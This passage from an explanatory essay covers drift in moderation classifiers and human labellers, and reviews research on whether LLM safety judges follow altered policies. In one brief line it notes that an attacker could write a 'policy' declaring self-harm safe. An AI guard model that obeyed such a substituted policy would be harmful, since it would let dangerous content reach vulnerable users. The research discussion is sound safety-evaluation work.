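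After an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples. The selection favours toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss, but also includes harmless comments it is likely to flag and some borderline ones. Recall on toxic comments rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate.

The gain on DynaHate came with more false alarms, which recall doesn't measure. The recall figures and the published accuracy together imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 63% of harmless comments before the update and 71% afterwards. On Civil Comments it wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of harmless comments both before and after, so the improvement there came with little change in false alarms.

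Xin and colleagues also report that their chosen examples worked better than 800 random ones, which raised recall to only 85.0% and 81.7%. This comparison is doubtful. They report that the classifier updated with random examples had lower recall but also missed fewer toxic comments as a share of all comments, which can't happen if both classifiers were tested on the same comments. The figures for the chosen examples imply that half of the Civil Comments test set was toxic, while those for the random examples imply a third. Either the two classifiers were tested on different comments or the figures contain an error, so it isn't clear how much the choice of examples helped.

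Automatic retraining also gives whoever labels the 800 examples the power to change what the classifier treats as isolation, even though the approved definition stays the same. The operator should at least run the updated classifier on the fixed cases before it goes live, and show any changed results to the people who approved the category.

### People drift too

Most of these checks treat human labels as the right answer. But people's judgments also move, and they often don't notice.

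In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered them money to be consistent. The same thing happened with threatening faces when those became rarer. When clearly unethical proposals for scientific studies became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

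A company that fixes its chatbot would create the same conditions. Suppose serious isolation falls from half of the review queue to 6%. Reviewers may start to flag remarks that they used to pass. If they do, the monthly count will fall by less than the harm did, and managers could conclude that the fix had failed or that they needed a stricter one. The company can reduce this risk by keeping a steady proportion of clear cases in the queue, and can measure the shift by adding old conversations whose labels it knows.

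Rarity can also have the opposite effect and make people miss more of what they are looking for. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing a long conversation combines Wolfe's task, finding something, with Levari's, deciding what it is. A reviewer might therefore overlook a serious remark in the middle and also flag a mild one at the end, so it would be unwise to assume the direction of drift without checking.

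A whole profession's concepts can shift over decades. In *Concept Creep* (2016), Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had widened their concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Each had come to cover both new kinds of case and milder ones. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated aggression by a schoolchild against a less powerful one. Later definitions included bullying among adults at work and people online, and some no longer required repetition. Haslam's evidence came from the history of these definitions, so it tells us more about what experts wrote than about how any particular labeller would judge a case.

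Haslam didn't claim that widening a concept is always a mistake, and the lonely user's case suggests why. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour in close relationships a crime in 2015, and cutting a partner off from their friends is a typical example. A reviewer who called this abuse in 1985 might have seemed to be drifting from the accepted definition. Old cases with settled labels can show that reviewers have changed, but not whether they or the old labels are right. If the disagreement is about values, it should go back to whoever approved the category.

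Definitions can also shift within a single labeling session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for grading the output of language models. The practitioners needed criteria before they could grade, but they worked out many of them along the way. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It is a normal part of writing a good definition, since nobody thinks of every boundary case in advance, but it means that labels from the start of the session follow different rules from labels at the end. Before a company counts the labels, its staff should settle the wording of the definition and recheck the early cases against it.

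Answers that cast doubt on the definition itself are harder to handle. In a pilot test, Reynolds gave three small models two conflicting instructions and then told them to follow "the previous instruction". The models were expected to point out the ambiguity, but each picked an instruction, and they didn't all pick the same one. Reynolds now suspects that the expected response may not be the only defensible one, but has left it in place until reviewers who haven't seen the models' answers can decide. A company could treat a doubtful definition in the same way. Otherwise, staff may adjust the definition until it fits whatever the classifier already does.

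### Whether classifiers obey a new definition

Once the right people approve new wording, the classifier still has to follow it. The benchmark of modified definitions that Reynolds cites comes from *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, by Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026). They had 13 models, including three built for safety work, judge whether a user's request was safe.

The judges first received an ordinary safety policy and then two altered versions. One classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of a listed subject as unsafe, even a request for information about self-harm support. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, when more than 15% should have changed.

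An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. When Alloula and colleagues removed the policy, the judges agreed with the human labels about as well as before. Their good scores showed that their default judgments were already close to the standard policy, but gave little evidence of whether they were using it. A company that tests its classifier only on the definition it has always used could wrongly conclude from a high score that the classifier is applying that definition.

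The judges did seem to understand the new definitions, since they followed the same rules far more often when asked to sort prompts into classes 1 and 2. In another test, the policy defined only ball sports as unsafe. Most of the judges sorted the examples perfectly. But on harmful content unrelated to sport, which this policy counted as safe, Tiny Aya (a small model from Cohere) and the Claude models got between 15% and 45% of the answers wrong, suggesting that they applied a strange new rule more reliably than they set aside an old one.

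This is moderately encouraging for "engineered isolation", because a model that hasn't already learned to treat the subject as safe or unsafe has less to unlearn. An exception would be harder to add, because a classifier that had learned to treat violence as unsafe might keep flagging frank talk about leaving a violent partner even after the company approved wording that allowed it. This resistance to change is partly useful, since an attacker could also write a "policy" in which self-harm is safe. The exact rates may be out of date, because the judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

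Models adapt more readily to new facts than to new rules. Alloula and colleagues also wrote 194 English prompts using slang and events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. An operator might therefore only need to add a line to the instructions to handle a change like the new meaning of "spring cleaning".

Some developers train guard models to follow changing lists, and their results look better. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about the listed categories before giving a verdict, then tested it on WildGuardTest, a set of prompts they hadn't used in training. The model's F1 score was 0.772 with its usual list and 0.823 with the test's own list, so it used the new categories without retraining. But the test was fairly easy, because most people would call the harms on the new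 list harmful anyway, and the model never had to accept something it had learned to reject. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the method only works if users can describe the harm they are worried about.

The results from Roblox, the games platform, are harder to interpret. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model meant to adapt to unfamiliar taxonomies. On a test based on Roblox's own 25 categories, which include paid random items and sending users to other platforms, it scored 79.6%, while Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5%. But the developers had generated much of its training data from a policy document of safety categories and their definitions. When they left out those artificial examples, the score fell to 20.3%. Nandwana and colleagues reasonably take this as proof of the artificial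 data's value. The drop also suggests that the model had mostly learned Roblox's rules in training, and would do much worse on a list that was new to it.

These findings are compatible with those of Alloula and colleagues. A guard model can often use a longer list of familiar harms, but it may not follow wording that contradicts its training, and it may need examples before it can apply unusual categories. A company can test which of these applies to its own change. Staff could choose 100 conversations whose label should change under the new definition and 100 similar ones whose label should stay the same. If the classifier changes 30 of the first 100 and 5 of the second, it has missed 70 of the intended changes and introduced 5 new errors. Reporting only the total, 35 changes in 200, would hide both problems. The staff could then add training examples or replace the category's name with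 a neutral code, and run the test again. They should also repeat it whenever the company replaces the underlying model, because the new one may fail to follow different parts of the definition.
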